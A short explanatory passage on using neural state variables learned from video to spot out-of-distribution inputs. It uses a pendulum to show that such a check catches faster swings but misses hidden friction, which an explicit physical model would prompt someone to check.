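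Neural state variables might help to identify where a learned model of an unfamiliar system stops being reliable. Before trusting a prediction, someone could encode the new frames and check whether the resulting state lies among those from training. This check would detect a pendulum swinging faster than any in the training videos, but not one with a stiff bearing. Two frames of a pendulum with extra friction can look exactly like two frames of one without it, so the state would pass the check and the prediction would still be wrong. Someone using the pendulum equation would at least know to check the bearing for friction.
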